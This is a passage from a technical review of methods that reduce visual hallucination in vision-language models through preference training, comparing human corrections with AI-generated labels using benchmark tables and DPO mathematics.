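This is the DPO loss with one added weight, *S*, which is the sum of the severity scores in the rejected response divided by its number of sentences. The description of the sleeping cat has two sentences, so if the one with the imaginary laptop gets a severity of 3, *S* is 1.5. If training makes the corrected text 1.5 times as probable and the original half as probable, the bracket is 0.405 + 1.5 × 0.693 = 1.445, compared with 1.099 in plain DPO. With a severity of 1, *S* would be 0.5 and the bracket 0.752. A six-sentence description with a single error of severity 3 also has an *S* of 0.5, so the weight depends on how frequent the errors are as well as how severe.

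Xiao and colleagues tested the parts of the method on LLaVA-1.5:

| Training | Object HalBench, response level | AMBER Hal | AMBER Cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| Rewriting without the detector | 42.1% | 32.4% | 52.1% |
| Coarse GPT-4V feedback | 17.0% | 27.3% | 53.6% |
| Detector and rewriter, plain DPO | 6.7% | 15.5% | 47.8% |
| Detector and rewriter, severity weights | 5.3% | 13.4% | 47.3% |

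Most of the improvement comes from the detector. When LLaVA rewrote responses without being told where the errors were, the resulting pairs barely helped. The severity weights add only 1.4 points on Object HalBench, or about four responses out of 300.

Part of the method's advantage over coarse feedback comes from the model saying less, since its coverage is 6.3 points lower. But this can't be the main reason for the overall improvement, because coverage fell by only 7% relative to the untrained model, while AMBER's mention-level hallucination rate fell by 73%, from 7.8% to 2.1%. The method reduced errors about actions and relationships less, which Xiao and colleagues attribute partly to a shortage of such errors in the training pairs.

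The abstract reports reductions of 76.3% on Object HalBench and 36.1% on AMBER, but the rates in the results work out to reductions of 88.6% and 63.2%. The abstract may describe an earlier set of experiments.

A rewriter can leave an error in place or add a new one. *Beyond Seeing* (Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad, 2026) looked for such failures in the 8,386 pairs that Xiao and colleagues had released. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini reviewed each pair with its image. A pair passed if either model approved it, and 7,818 did. LLaVA-1.5-7B then tried to repair the preferred texts in the rejected pairs, and GPT-4.1-mini approved 244 of the repairs.

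These judgements depend heavily on the prompt. When Alqahtani and colleagues added two worked examples to it, the number of rejected pairs rose from 568 to 1,254. No person checked the decisions, so it's unclear which prompt produced more accurate judgements.

The extra checking made little difference to the trained model. LLaVA-1.5-7B started with a response-level hallucination rate of 53.0% on Object HalBench. Plain DPO on the original pairs lowered it to 37.7%, and the original severity weights gave 38.0%. The checked and repaired pairs, with a new severity-based loss, gave 36.0%, or five fewer responses with hallucinations than plain DPO. The two-example prompt gave a worse result, 40.3%. All of these models covered slightly fewer objects on AMBER than LLaVA-1.5-7B did before this training.

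The reductions are much smaller than those Xiao and colleagues reported, even for plain DPO on the original pairs. Alqahtani and colleagues made only one pass over the data (about 260 updates), which may explain some of the gap.

### Why imitating GPT-4V increases hallucination

GPT-4V's descriptions can also serve directly as training text, but this is riskier than using it as a judge. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their RLHF-V model on such descriptions, and its hallucination rate rose. Most of the increase was in invented objects. On MHumanEval, the number of responses with invented objects rose from 32 to 66 out of 146, while position errors rose from 11 to 15 and number errors from 21 to 30. On MMHal-Bench, the hallucination rate rose from 52.1% to 62.5%.

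Fine-tuning a smaller model on GPT-4V's descriptions can teach it to hallucinate, partly because GPT-4V takes images at 7.6 times the resolution, according to Yu and colleagues, and has a stronger language model. GPT-4V's description of a street might mention a handbag that is too blurry for the smaller model to recognize. Training on that description can't teach the smaller model to recognize the bag, but it can teach it to mention handbags when describing streets, including streets that have none. Yu and colleagues credit the general idea to a talk by the researcher John Schulman.

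Rewriting the model's own response largely avoids this problem, but VLFeedback avoids it less well. GPT-4V is one of the twelve models in its pool, so it should answer about a third of the instructions and appear in about a sixth of the pairs. Its responses averaged 4.70 in its own ratings, against 3.95 for the next-best model, so they are usually the preferred ones in their pairs. Silkie still hallucinated less than Qwen-VL-Chat. Some GPT-4V text is therefore tolerable in preference training, perhaps because most pairs compare responses from other models and each pair also includes a rejected response.

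### Checking one claim at a time

In *RLAIF-V*, Yu and colleagues sample several responses to each prompt from the model being trained, changing only the random seed. Responses sampled this way tend to share a style, so the preferred and rejected texts should differ mainly in content. The method uses no proprietary model and no text from a stronger model.

Claim checking then works as in the cat example. Llama 3 8B, a small language model, splits the responses into claims, leaves out opinions and writes the yes/no questions. The labeler model answers them one at a time.

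Imagine a photograph of a station platform with a clock that reads 11:20 and two people on a red bench. The model in training writes three descriptions:

- **A:** The clock above the platform reads 11:20. Two people sit on a red bench.
- **B:** The clock above the platform reads 10:55. Two people sit on a red bench.
- **C:** The clock above the platform reads 10:55. Three people sit on a red bench beside a suitcase.

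For description C, the labeler might produce these probabilities:

| Question | Yes | No | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a clock above the platform? | 0.97 | 0.02 | Accepted |
| Does the clock read 10:55? | 0.31 | 0.66 | Rejected |
| Are three people sitting on the bench? | 0.22 | 0.75 | Rejected |
| Is the bench red? | 0.92 | 0.06 | Accepted |
| Is there a suitcase beside the bench? | 0.47 | 0.50 | Rejected |

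C has three rejected claims, so it scores −3. If the labeler judges the other descriptions correctly, B scores −1 and A scores 0. All three pairs have unequal scores, and the method keeps two of them at random. If it keeps the pair of B and C, the preferred description, B, gives the wrong time on the clock. This does no harm here, because the error is in an opening sentence that both descriptions share, and that sentence's terms cancel in the DPO loss. The model therefore learns only about the people and the suitcase from this pair.

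The score doesn't account for the labeler's confidence. The claim about the suitcase, rejected by a margin of 0.03, counts as much as the claim about the third person, rejected by 0.53. The score also leaves out correct claims, which favors short responses. A description with two errors in ten claims ranks below one with a single error in four, although 80% of the first description's claims are correct, compared with 75% of the second's.

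Yu and colleagues also tried scoring responses by the share of claims rejected rather than the number, but this worked less well. Humans agreed with 83.3% of the resulting preference pairs, compared with 96.7% when the number was used. After training, the response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 27.1% with the share and 13.3% with the number.

Some evidence suggests that the preference for short responses carries through to the trained model. Yu and colleagues used their 12-billion-parameter model to choose the best of 64 responses by LLaVA-1.5-7B. Before they corrected for length, its choices were on average 7.7 words shorter than ordinary responses. They don't report object coverage, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from shorter descriptions.

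At the start of each of the four training rounds, the latest version of the model responds to new instructions and the labeler scores the responses. The model is then trained with DPO for four passes over the resulting pairs. Without new responses, more and more of the pairs would correct mistakes that the model no longer makes.

LLaVA-1.5-7B achieved the 81% reduction on Object HalBench after training on labels from the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT. On MHumanEval, the share of its responses containing an error of some type fell from 67.1% to 44.5% (from 98 responses to 65), a relative reduction of only 34%. That share would still be too high for most uses, even though the model now rarely invented common objects.

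Yu and colleagues also had a model label its own responses, using a version of the 12-billion-parameter OmniLMM with no earlier preference training. Its response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell by 76.8%, and its hallucination rate on MHumanEval was 35.6%, below GPT-4V's 45.9%. An earlier version of the paper gave the MHumanEval rate as 29.5%.

A model can correct itself without outside information, probably because checking a claim is easier than writing a description. If it wrongly describes a laptop on a table with cups because it associates these objects, that association has less influence when it answers a direct question about the laptop. The model can then reject claims it wrote earlier. It can't fix errors that it makes both when describing an image and when answering questions about it, such as misreading the same clock twice.

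Self-labeling reduced the model's errors but didn't make it as useful as GPT-4V. Yu and colleagues built a benchmark, RefoMB, in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses with GPT-4V's, using a long, human-corrected description of each image. On its 261 test instructions, self-labeling raised OmniLMM's win rate for trustworthiness from 45.4% to 54.8%. Its overall win rate, which also includes helpfulness, rose from 16.5% to 25.9%.

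### AI labels compared on equal amounts of data

Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same amount of data from each of several sources. The rates below are response-level hallucination rates on Object HalBench, where the model's rate was 54.5% before this training.

| Source of labels | Agreement with people | Hallucination rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Claim checking by LLaVA-NeXT | 96.7% | 20.6% |
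| Claim checking by a smaller labeler | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4V ratings from VLFeedback | 92.3% | 37.9% |
| Whole-response scoring by an open model | 66.7% | 53.1% |

Yu and colleagues compared claim checking with whole-response scoring, changing only how responses were evaluated. For whole-response scoring, the labeler followed a long prompt listing several criteria and gave one overall score. Training on those scores barely changed the hallucination rate, while claim checking cut it by more than half. Evidently, an open model from 2024 could judge single facts well enough to be useful but couldn't reliably combine those judgments into an overall score for a paragraph.

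The result for GPT-4V is harder to interpret. VLFeedback's responses come from twelve models, so they contain many errors that LLaVA-1.5-7B would seldom make. Its labels also reward helpfulness, which Object HalBench doesn't measure. GPT-4V might have done much better if it had checked claims in LLaVA's own responses.

The smaller labeler also agreed with people slightly less often than GPT-4V did, yet its labels produced a better model, so label accuracy can't be the only factor. A likely reason is that claim checking used LLaVA's own responses.

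### Agreement between GPT-4V and people

Published figures for how often GPT-4V agrees with people on VLFeedback range from 76% to 92%. The 76% figure comes from Li and colleagues, who asked people to compare the overall quality of two responses using the same guidelines as GPT-4V. On 200 random pairs, GPT-4V agreed with the human annotators 76% of the time, as often as two groups of human annotators agreed with each other. On another 200 pairs, drawn from the instructions meant to provoke harmful answers, GPT-4V agreed with people 71% of the time, and the human groups agreed with each other 69% of the time.

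*Silkie* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2023), the first paper on the dataset, reported higher agreement, at 83.1% from three annotators and 100 pairs. The question was the same, but the sample was smaller and the dataset didn't yet include the instructions meant to provoke harmful answers. Sampling error is about four percentage points for 100 pairs and three for 200, so chance could account for the difference.

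*RLAIF-V* calculates its 92.3% agreement by a different rule. It counts a label as correct if people think the preferred response is at least as good as the rejected one, so ties count as agreement. Suppose people agree with the labeler on 68 of 100 pairs, disagree on 8, and see no difference on 24. Agreement is 92% by this rule, but it would be 80% if people had to choose and split the ties evenly. The same labels could therefore produce figures close to those in both sets of papers.

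The *RLAIF-V* percentages may also come from very few pairs. Agreement on 29, 27 and 20 pairs out of 30 would give 96.7%, 90.0% and 66.7%, and 24 out of 26 would give 92.3%. With so few pairs, the gap between claim checking by LLaVA-NeXT and GPT-4V's ratings would be one extra disagreement. Whole-response scoring, at 66.7%, would still be clearly worse, with 10 disagreements in 30 pairs even when ties count in the labeler's favor.

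## Human and AI labels compared on equal numbers of examples

When a labeler model agrees with people, that shows its choices are sensible, but not that they train a better model than human labels would. Three research groups tested this by training the same model on RLHF-V's human corrections and on AI labels, keeping either the number of examples or the prompts the same. Human corrections reduced hallucination more than GPT-4V's ratings did. Compared with AI labels on the trained model's own responses, human corrections reduced hallucination about as much in one test and far less in another.

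### Corrections against GPT-4V's ratings

Li and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen-VL-Chat on RLHF-V's 1,400 corrections and another on 1,400 response pairs from their own VLFeedback dataset. Each pair contained the responses GPT-4V had rated highest and lowest for a randomly chosen prompt.

The human corrections improved the model's grade on MMHal-Bench, while the AI ratings left it about the same. On tests of general ability, the ratings improved MM-Vet and the perception half of MME, while the corrections lowered MM-Vet and the cognition half of MME, which covers tasks such as code and mathematics. Li and colleagues conclude that AI labels bring more comprehensive improvements than human ones. Their results support this for general ability, but the human data did better on their own hallucination test. That finding is easier to trust because they had built the AI dataset.

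Unsurprisingly, the 1,400 ratings did little to reduce hallucination. GPT-4V's scores reflect general quality, so the differences within many pairs may have little to do with what is in the image. The best and worst responses also usually come from different models, so they differ in style and length.

The amount of training is also a concern. Li and colleagues used 1,000 update steps, and their main training run used batches of 256. If they kept that batch size, each model was trained on every pair about 180 times, compared with seven in the original RLHF-V training. Both models had the same number of steps, but this much repetition may do more harm with one dataset than with the other.

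*Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger comparison, made at Apple. The researchers had not built any of the existing datasets they tested, although their paper also introduces their own method, which needs no labels. They trained LLaVA-1.6-7B with plain DPO on 5,000 random examples from each dataset. One was POVID, in which the preferred response is an existing answer and the rejected response is a copy with mistakes inserted by GPT-4V. They also made a similar dataset by having GPT-4 insert mistakes into highly rated VLFeedback responses.

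MMHal-Bench's usual judge doesn't receive the image. Amirloo and colleagues found that it sometimes marks correct details as hallucinations because the reference answer leaves them out, so they added a version in which the judge, GPT-4o, receives the image.

| Training data (5,000 examples) | MMHal-Bench | MMHal-Bench, judge sees image | LLaVA Bench | MM-Vet | Object coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
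| None | 2.95 | 2.75 | 80.9 | 43.9 | 68.1% |
| RLHF-V, human corrections | 3.25 | 3.35 | 72.1 | 39.7 | 64.7% |
| VLFeedback, GPT-4V ratings | 2.92 | 3.00 | 83.1 | 43.2 | 68.0% |
| POVID, mistakes added by GPT-4V | 2.93 | 2.93 | 81.9 | 43.4 | 71.8% |
| VLFeedback responses, mistakes added by GPT-4 | 3.39 | 3.33 | 86.7 | 38.0 | 68.7% |

Small differences in this table mean little, because another table in the same paper gives the untrained model 3.06 on MMHal-Bench instead of 2.95, and 79.0 on LLaVA Bench instead of 80.9. With the judge that sees the image, the human data leads GPT-4V's ratings by 0.35, which is much larger than the 0.11 difference between the two MMHal-Bench scores.

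The model trained on human corrections led, but it also lost almost nine points on LLaVA Bench and mentioned fewer of the objects in the image, so it probably avoided some errors by saying less.

GPT-4's inserted mistakes worked about as well against hallucination as the human corrections, and without the loss of coverage. These pairs resemble segment corrections, since the two texts are nearly the same except where one is wrong. This suggests that the human data beat GPT-4V's ratings mainly because of its form. But form can't be the whole explanation, because POVID's pairs have the same form and reached only 2.93. Amirloo and colleagues also made three sets of inserted mistakes using only prompts from LLaVA's original training data, and those reached between 2.96 and 3.02, so the variety of the prompts seems to matter as well.

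### A pattern in the edits

Edited text can also teach a model something unintended. Amirloo and colleagues trained a LLaVA-1.5-7B reward model on RLHF-V. It picked the preferred response in 86% of held-out RLHF-V pairs but only 12% of POVID pairs, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A reward model trained on POVID picked the preferred response in only 24% of RLHF-V pairs.

The edited text is the better one in RLHF-V but the worse one in POVID. Amirloo and colleagues suspect that the reward models learned to tell original text from edited text, which would explain scores so far below 50%. If they are right, human corrections contain a shallow bias, contrary to what the RLHF-V paper argues. A model trained with DPO might pick up the same cue, but this experiment didn't test that.

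### The same prompts with human and AI labels

In *RLAIF-V*, Yu and colleagues kept the prompts fixed instead of the number of pairs. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the RLHF-V data. For comparison, they sampled new responses to the same instructions from LLaVA-1.5-7B and had LLaVA-NeXT check the claims in them. In another run, they replaced the preferred response in each AI-labeled pair with the human-corrected text.

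| Training data | Object HalBench, response level | Object HalBench, mention level | AMBER accuracy | AMBER F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 27.8% | 73.5% | 77.7 |
| Human corrections | 28.5% | 12.3% | 76.4% | 84.6 |
| AI labels on LLaVA's own responses | 10.1% | 4.7% | 80.1% | 86.1 |
| Human-corrected text as the preferred response | 25.7% | 11.8% | 73.3% | 83.0 |

The AI labels reduced the response-level rate by 44.4 points, compared with 26.0 for the human corrections. However, this is a poor test of human judgment against a model's because the texts differed as well as the labels. LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote none of the responses that the annotators corrected.

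Yu and colleagues say that swapping in human-corrected text improved the preferred responses and made the labels more accurate, yet most of the AI-labeled pairs' advantage over the human data disappeared. The AI-labeled pairs therefore probably did better because of where their text came from, not because LLaVA-NeXT judged images better than people did.

The number of pairs could differ too. The AI-feedback method allows two pairs per instruction, while a human correction supplies one, so the AI set may have been up to twice as large. The method also drops pairs with very short preferred responses until the preferred and rejected responses differ in length by less than a word on average. If the human pairs were not filtered this way, they kept any length difference that editing introduced.

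Several of the researchers, including Tianyu Yu and Yuan Yao, had worked on both datasets. They therefore had less reason than most to want the human data to look bad, although they were presenting the newer method.

In a similar test on LLaVA-1.6-7B, Amirloo and colleagues compared the full set of about 5,700 human corrections with online DPO, in which the model generates new responses to the same prompts during training and LLaVA-1.6-34B picks the better one. The judge that was given the image graded the two almost equally, at 3.26 for the human corrections and 3.27 for the AI labels. The AI labels lowered other scores much less. With them, the model scored 79.7 on LLaVA Bench, against 70.6 with human corrections, 41.0 against 37.2 on MM-Vet, and 68.1% against 64.3% on object coverage.

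The narrow scope of the RLHF-V data, which Li and colleagues blame for the loss of general ability after training on human corrections, may explain part of that loss, but the corrected pairs themselves seem to cause more of it. With the same prompts and AI labels, the loss on LLaVA Bench vanished and the loss on MM-Vet shrank by more than half. The pairs with GPT-4's inserted mistakes used VLFeedback's broad mix of prompts, and MM-Vet still fell to 38.0.

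It is less clear why AI labels outperformed human labels by 18 points in one test but only matched them in the other. The tests used different benchmarks, which could easily give different results. The labeling methods also differed, since LLaVA-NeXT checked single claims and LLaVA-1.6-34B compared whole responses.

LLaVA-1.6-34B chose the human-corrected version in 93.9% of held-out RLHF-V pairs. A model could therefore have supplied most of the preference labels for these pairs, so the annotators' main contribution was finding the errors and writing the corrections.

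### Training on both

A developer who already has human corrections can combine them with AI labels. Yu and colleagues added the RLHF-V data to their AI-labeled data, and the share of Object HalBench responses without a hallucination rose further. Adding pairs from HA-DPO, which were built by automatic rules, also helped. If they added these sets without removing any AI-labeled data, the model had more data in total, which may explain some of the gain.

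Amirloo and colleagues tried a mixture in which human corrections replaced some AI labels instead of adding to them. Each training example was equally likely to be a human-corrected pair or a fresh pair labeled by LLaVA-1.6-34B. The mixture scored 3.16 on MMHal-Bench with the judge that sees the image, slightly below the 3.26 and 3.27 for the two sources alone. Its LLaVA Bench score of 78.5 was close to the score for AI labels. Together, the two experiments suggest that human corrections are worth adding if they already exist, but there is little sign that a mixture beats the same amount of AI-labeled data.

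### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer work mostly compares AI-labeled datasets with one another. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on POVID and on RLAIF-V data. They call these "human preference datasets" in their abstract, although models produced both sets of preference labels. They used plain DPO and their own variant, EMPO, which also trains on altered images and instructions and gives extra weight to the words for key objects.

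| Training data | Entries | Object HalBench, plain DPO | Object HalBench, EMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 52.3% | 52.3% |
| POVID | 17,332 | 48.9% | 38.1% |
| RLAIF-V | 81,342 | 19.1% | 7.2% |

With plain DPO, the gap between the two AI-labeled datasets, RLAIF-V and POVID, is 30 points, wider than the 18 points between human and AI labels in Yu and colleagues' test. The RLAIF-V set is almost five times as large, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, AI-labeled datasets differ so much that a result for one is weak evidence about another. If human corrections had worked as well here as they did for Yu and colleagues, they would have beaten POVID.

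Nam and Jeong (2026) report still lower rates in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*. Their method, ViPSy, uses an image generator to draw new pictures from the model's descriptions, and a judge model lists the objects that appear in both the original and the new pictures. The model then writes new responses with this list as a hint, and the judge picks the best and worst. ViPSy cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 51.3% to 4.0%, compared with 8.6% for RLAIF-V.

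The only human-labeled entry in their comparison is LLaVA-RLHF, at 52.6%. It learned from rankings, so it is a poor proxy for human corrections. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Nam and Jeong trained a model on RLHF-V data. AI methods have improved since 2024, but the main evidence on how they compare with human corrections still comes from the three earlier tests.

### Reduction per thousand examples

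Dividing the published fall in hallucination by the number of labeled examples gives a cruder comparison. The rates below come from MHumanEval and cover all types of hallucination. For RLHF-V, the baseline is Muffin after tuning on VQAv2, so that the fall reflects only the corrections.

| Dataset and model | Before | After | Examples | Points per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V, Muffin | 65.1% | 55.5% | 1,400 responses | 9.6 ÷ 1.4 = 6.9 |
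| RLAIF-V, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.1% | 44.5% | 16,000 instructions | 22.6 ÷ 16 = 1.4 |
| RLAIF-V, OmniLMM | 52.7% | 35.6% | 16,000 instructions | 17.1 ÷ 16 = 1.1 |
| VLFeedback, Qwen-VL-Chat | 61.0% | 54.1% | 82,400 instructions | 6.9 ÷ 82.4 = 0.08 |

LLaVA-RLHF is missing because its MHumanEval rate has no matching figure from before preference training. Its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench rose slightly during reinforcement learning, so its 10,000 rankings would score below zero there.

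In the table, a human correction appears about five times as effective as an RLAIF-V instruction and 80 times as effective as a VLFeedback one. These ratios greatly exaggerate the difference, because the first examples in a dataset usually help the most. Later examples increasingly repeat what the model has already learned, and fewer errors remain to be removed. Averaging over the whole dataset spreads the early gains across more examples, so a team that stops collecting early gets a better average.

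Amirloo and colleagues found that training on 5,000 VLFeedback examples raised the MMHal-Bench grade from a judge that sees the image by 0.25, while training on all 80,000 raised it by 0.24. The gain per thousand examples was therefore 0.05 with the smaller set and 0.003 with the full set, although the labels were of the same quality. The extra data raised the LLaVA Bench score from 83.1 to 90.6 but did not further improve the MMHal-Bench grade.

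A simple curve shows how far this could distort the comparison between RLHF-V and RLAIF-V. Suppose the total reduction after *n* thousand examples is

$$R(n) = R_{\max}\,\big(1 - e^{-n/k}\big)$$

where *R*_max is the most the data can ever achieve and *k* sets how quickly the gains run out. The average per thousand is *R*(*n*)/*n*. Choose *R*_max so that 16,000 instructions give the 22.6 points that LLaVA-1.5-7B actually gained. If *k* is 2, the first 1,400 instructions would already give 11.4 points, or 8.1 per thousand, which is better than the human corrections' 6.9. If *k* is 5, they would give 5.8 points, or 4.1 per thousand, which is worse. The totals in the table fit both cases. To tell them apart, someone would have to train on 1,400 AI-labeled instructions and measure the result.

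Yu and colleagues' test on shared prompts comes closer, because it uses one model and similar amounts of data. If the test used all 5,700 released corrections, the human data removed 26.0 ÷ 5.7 = 4.6 points per thousand corrections on Object HalBench, and the AI labels removed 44.4 ÷ 5.7 = 7.8 points per thousand instructions. But if every instruction supplied two AI-labeled pairs, the AI figure is only 3.9 points per thousand pairs, below the human figure. That wouldn't show that each AI-labeled pair is less useful, since half as many pairs might well have removed nearly as many points.

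The same test suggests that RLAIF-V's gains leveled off early. The AI labels on RLHF-V's prompts brought the response-level hallucination rate down to 10.1%, while the full RLAIF-V run, with 16,000 instructions, ended at 10.5%. The prompts differed, so this isn't a true learning curve, but the larger run did no better on this benchmark despite its extra instructions.

The reduction per thousand pairs also depends on the training recipe. With plain DPO, training on Xiao and colleagues' pairs lowered the Object HalBench score by 39.6 ÷ 8.386 = 4.7 points per thousand pairs, if the team trained on the 8,386 pairs it released. In a shorter training run by Alqahtani and colleagues, the same pairs lowered it by 15.3 ÷ 8.386 = 1.8 points per thousand. Alqahtani and colleagues also warn that the same number of passes over datasets of different sizes gives different numbers of updates, which is a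 problem for any comparison of this kind.

Finally, the result depends on how much the model hallucinated initially. Nam and Jeong averaged five hallucination measures from Object HalBench and AMBER. With ViPSy, the average fell from 25.2 to 3.7 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but only from 9.5 to 8.2 for the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The 2023 corrections would probably also look much less efficient on a current model.

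## Why corrections written for one model help another less

LLaVA-1.5-7B still hallucinated in 28.5% of responses after training on human corrections, compared with 10.1% after training on AI labels. Yu and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the annotators having corrected other models' mistakes, which LLaVA-1.5 may not make.

### Whose mistakes the annotators corrected

An appendix to *RLAIF-V* lists the models that wrote the responses in the released RLHF-V set. Muffin wrote 38.7% and the original LLaVA (1.0) wrote 28.8%. The rest came from Zephyr_MM (14.6%), InstructBLIP (13.1%) and Qwen-VL-Chat (4.9%), and none came from LLaVA-1.5-7B.

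Yu and colleagues then compared the models' strengths and weaknesses, using average grades on the eight question types in MMHal-Bench:

| Question type | LLaVA 1.5 | Muffin | LLaVA 1.0 | OmniLMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 3.83 | 1.92 | 0.67 | 4.92 |
| Adversarial | 2.08 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.33 |
| Comparison | 2.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 3.00 |
| Counting | 1.75 | 1.67 | 1.58 | 2.42 |
| Relation | 2.17 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 3.42 |
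| Environment | 2.67 | 2.33 | 1.25 | 3.42 |
| Holistic | 2.00 | 1.92 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| Other | 1.67 | 2.08 | 0.67 | 2.83 |
| Correlation with LLaVA 1.5 | 1.00 | −0.09 | −0.08 | 0.81 |

A correlation of 1 means that a model's grades rise and fall exactly in step with LLaVA 1.5's, and 0 means no linear relationship. Muffin and LLaVA 1.0 generated two thirds of the human set, and both have correlations slightly below zero.

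Eight data points are too few to show much, though. The 95% confidence interval for Muffin's correlation runs from about −0.75 to 0.66, which covers anything from opposite profiles to fairly similar ones. Leaving out the attribute questions would change LLaVA 1.0's correlation from −0.08 to 0.32. Each grade is an average over only 12 answers and reflects how informative they are as well as how accurate. LLaVA 1.5's grades in this table may also come from a different version or run, because they average 2.37, while the paper's main results give 1.86 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

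*When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that models err differently, from a much larger test of five models on 3,000 photographs. Some questions asked whether the image contained an object that was absent but typical of the scene, such as a baseball cap at a baseball game. Others assumed the absent object was present, such as "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" LLaVA-1.5-7B rejected the false assumption 6.3% of the time, InternVL3.5-8B 41.6% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 64.8%. LLaVA-1.5 would therefore have far more to learn from corrections of this mistake than Qwen2.5-VL would.

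The five models did have trouble with the same kinds of question. All were best at denying unrelated objects, worse at denying typical ones, and worst when the question was worded as if the object was there. This is a reason to expect a correction written for one model to help another somewhat.

### Why DPO struggles with unfamiliar text

There is also a mathematical reason to prefer a model's own responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, builds the method on a link between rewards and models. Suppose *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward for response *y* to prompt *x*. DPO aims for the model that maximizes

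$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The second term, the KL divergence, penalizes the model for drifting from the reference model. Putting everything under one logarithm turns the objective into

$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

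This is −β times the KL divergence between π and the following model, plus a constant:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

*Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models match, so the best possible model is π*, which is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the same formula.

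Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind RLHF-V, apply this to visual hallucination in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*. If the reference model almost never produces the preferred response, multiplying that response's probability by a moderate factor still leaves it tiny.

Suppose a model completes "Next to the cups is…" incorrectly with "a laptop" 70% of the time and correctly with "a bowl" about 30% of the time. It produces "an earthenware dish", an annotator's wording for the same bowl, once in 10,000 times. If the preferred ending gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, with β = 0.5, the preferred ending's probability is multiplied by *e*² ≈ 7.4 before all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

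| Ending | Before training | "An earthenware dish" preferred | "A bowl" preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laptop | 70% | 70% | 24% |
| A bowl | 30% | 30% | 76% |
| An earthenware dish | 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.003% |

Both preferred endings are true, but only the one the model already used has much effect.

This example leaves out the rejected response, and making that response less likely can account for much of a correction's benefit. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the pair fits equally well if "an earthenware dish" gets 0.5 and "a laptop" gets −0.5. In that case the laptop falls to 46% and the bowl rises to 54%, even though the annotator's wording remains very rare. An unfamiliar correction can therefore still help if the rejected text contains the model's own mistake. Corrections written for a different model may lack this advantage too, because the new model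 might hardly ever have generated "laptop" before training.

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that the size of each DPO update depends on how far apart the model has already moved the two responses. If training raises the preferred response's probability from one in 100 million to one in 100,000, its log-probability ratio is 6.9. With β = 0.5, the weight on that pair falls to about 6% of its starting value, although the model will still almost never write the response.

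Language models give every word some probability, so responses that the reference model is unlikely to generate are harder to learn, and how much harder depends heavily on β. *P²-DPO* (2026) goes too far in calling it mathematically impossible to learn responses that the reference model would never generate. With β = 0.1, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds of a response by about 22,000, which would raise the probability of "an earthenware dish" from 0.01% to 69%. The update weight in the previous example would also stay at 67% of its starting value.

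The term "on-policy" is also hard to apply to long responses. Yang and colleagues require a response's probability under the reference model to exceed a small threshold. But if a model gives each of 80 tokens a probability of 0.5, the whole response has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻²⁵, even if the model wrote it. The threshold makes more sense for single words in context. The theory gives good reason to expect trouble with unfamiliar text, but only experiments can show how much.

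### Making corrected text familiar before DPO

Yang and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of outside correction while avoiding the problem with unfamiliar text. Their method, on-policy alignment DPO (OPA-DPO), starts with LLaVA-1.5's responses to 4,800 prompts from the RLAIF-V dataset. GPT-4V receives the image, the response and a reference answer. It scores the hallucination in each sentence, records whether each error comes from misreading the image or from faulty language comprehension, and corrects the errors with as few changes as possible.

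The team then fine-tunes LLaVA-1.5 for two passes on the corrected responses and the reference answers, which makes the corrected text more probable. The fine-tuned model is both the starting point and the reference model for four passes of DPO, in which the corrected response and the reference answer are each preferred to the original response. The loss also rewards the model for assigning good answers a lower probability when 30% of the image is masked, and discourages it from lowering the probability of preferred responses. Without the masked-image term, 15.7% of the smaller model's AMBER descriptions got stuck in repetition.

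| Model and training | Object HalBench, response level | AMBER Hal | AMBER Cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55.7% | 34.7% | 51.6% |
| Fine-tuning only | 28.0% | 23.2% | 52.8% |
| DPO only | 23.0% | 22.6% | 48.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 13.0% | 11.6% | 47.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 51.0% | 31.8% | 51.9% |
| Fine-tuning only | 31.3% | 21.4% | 54.1% |
| DPO only | 32.7% | 27.5% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 16.3% | 12.8% | 48.3% |

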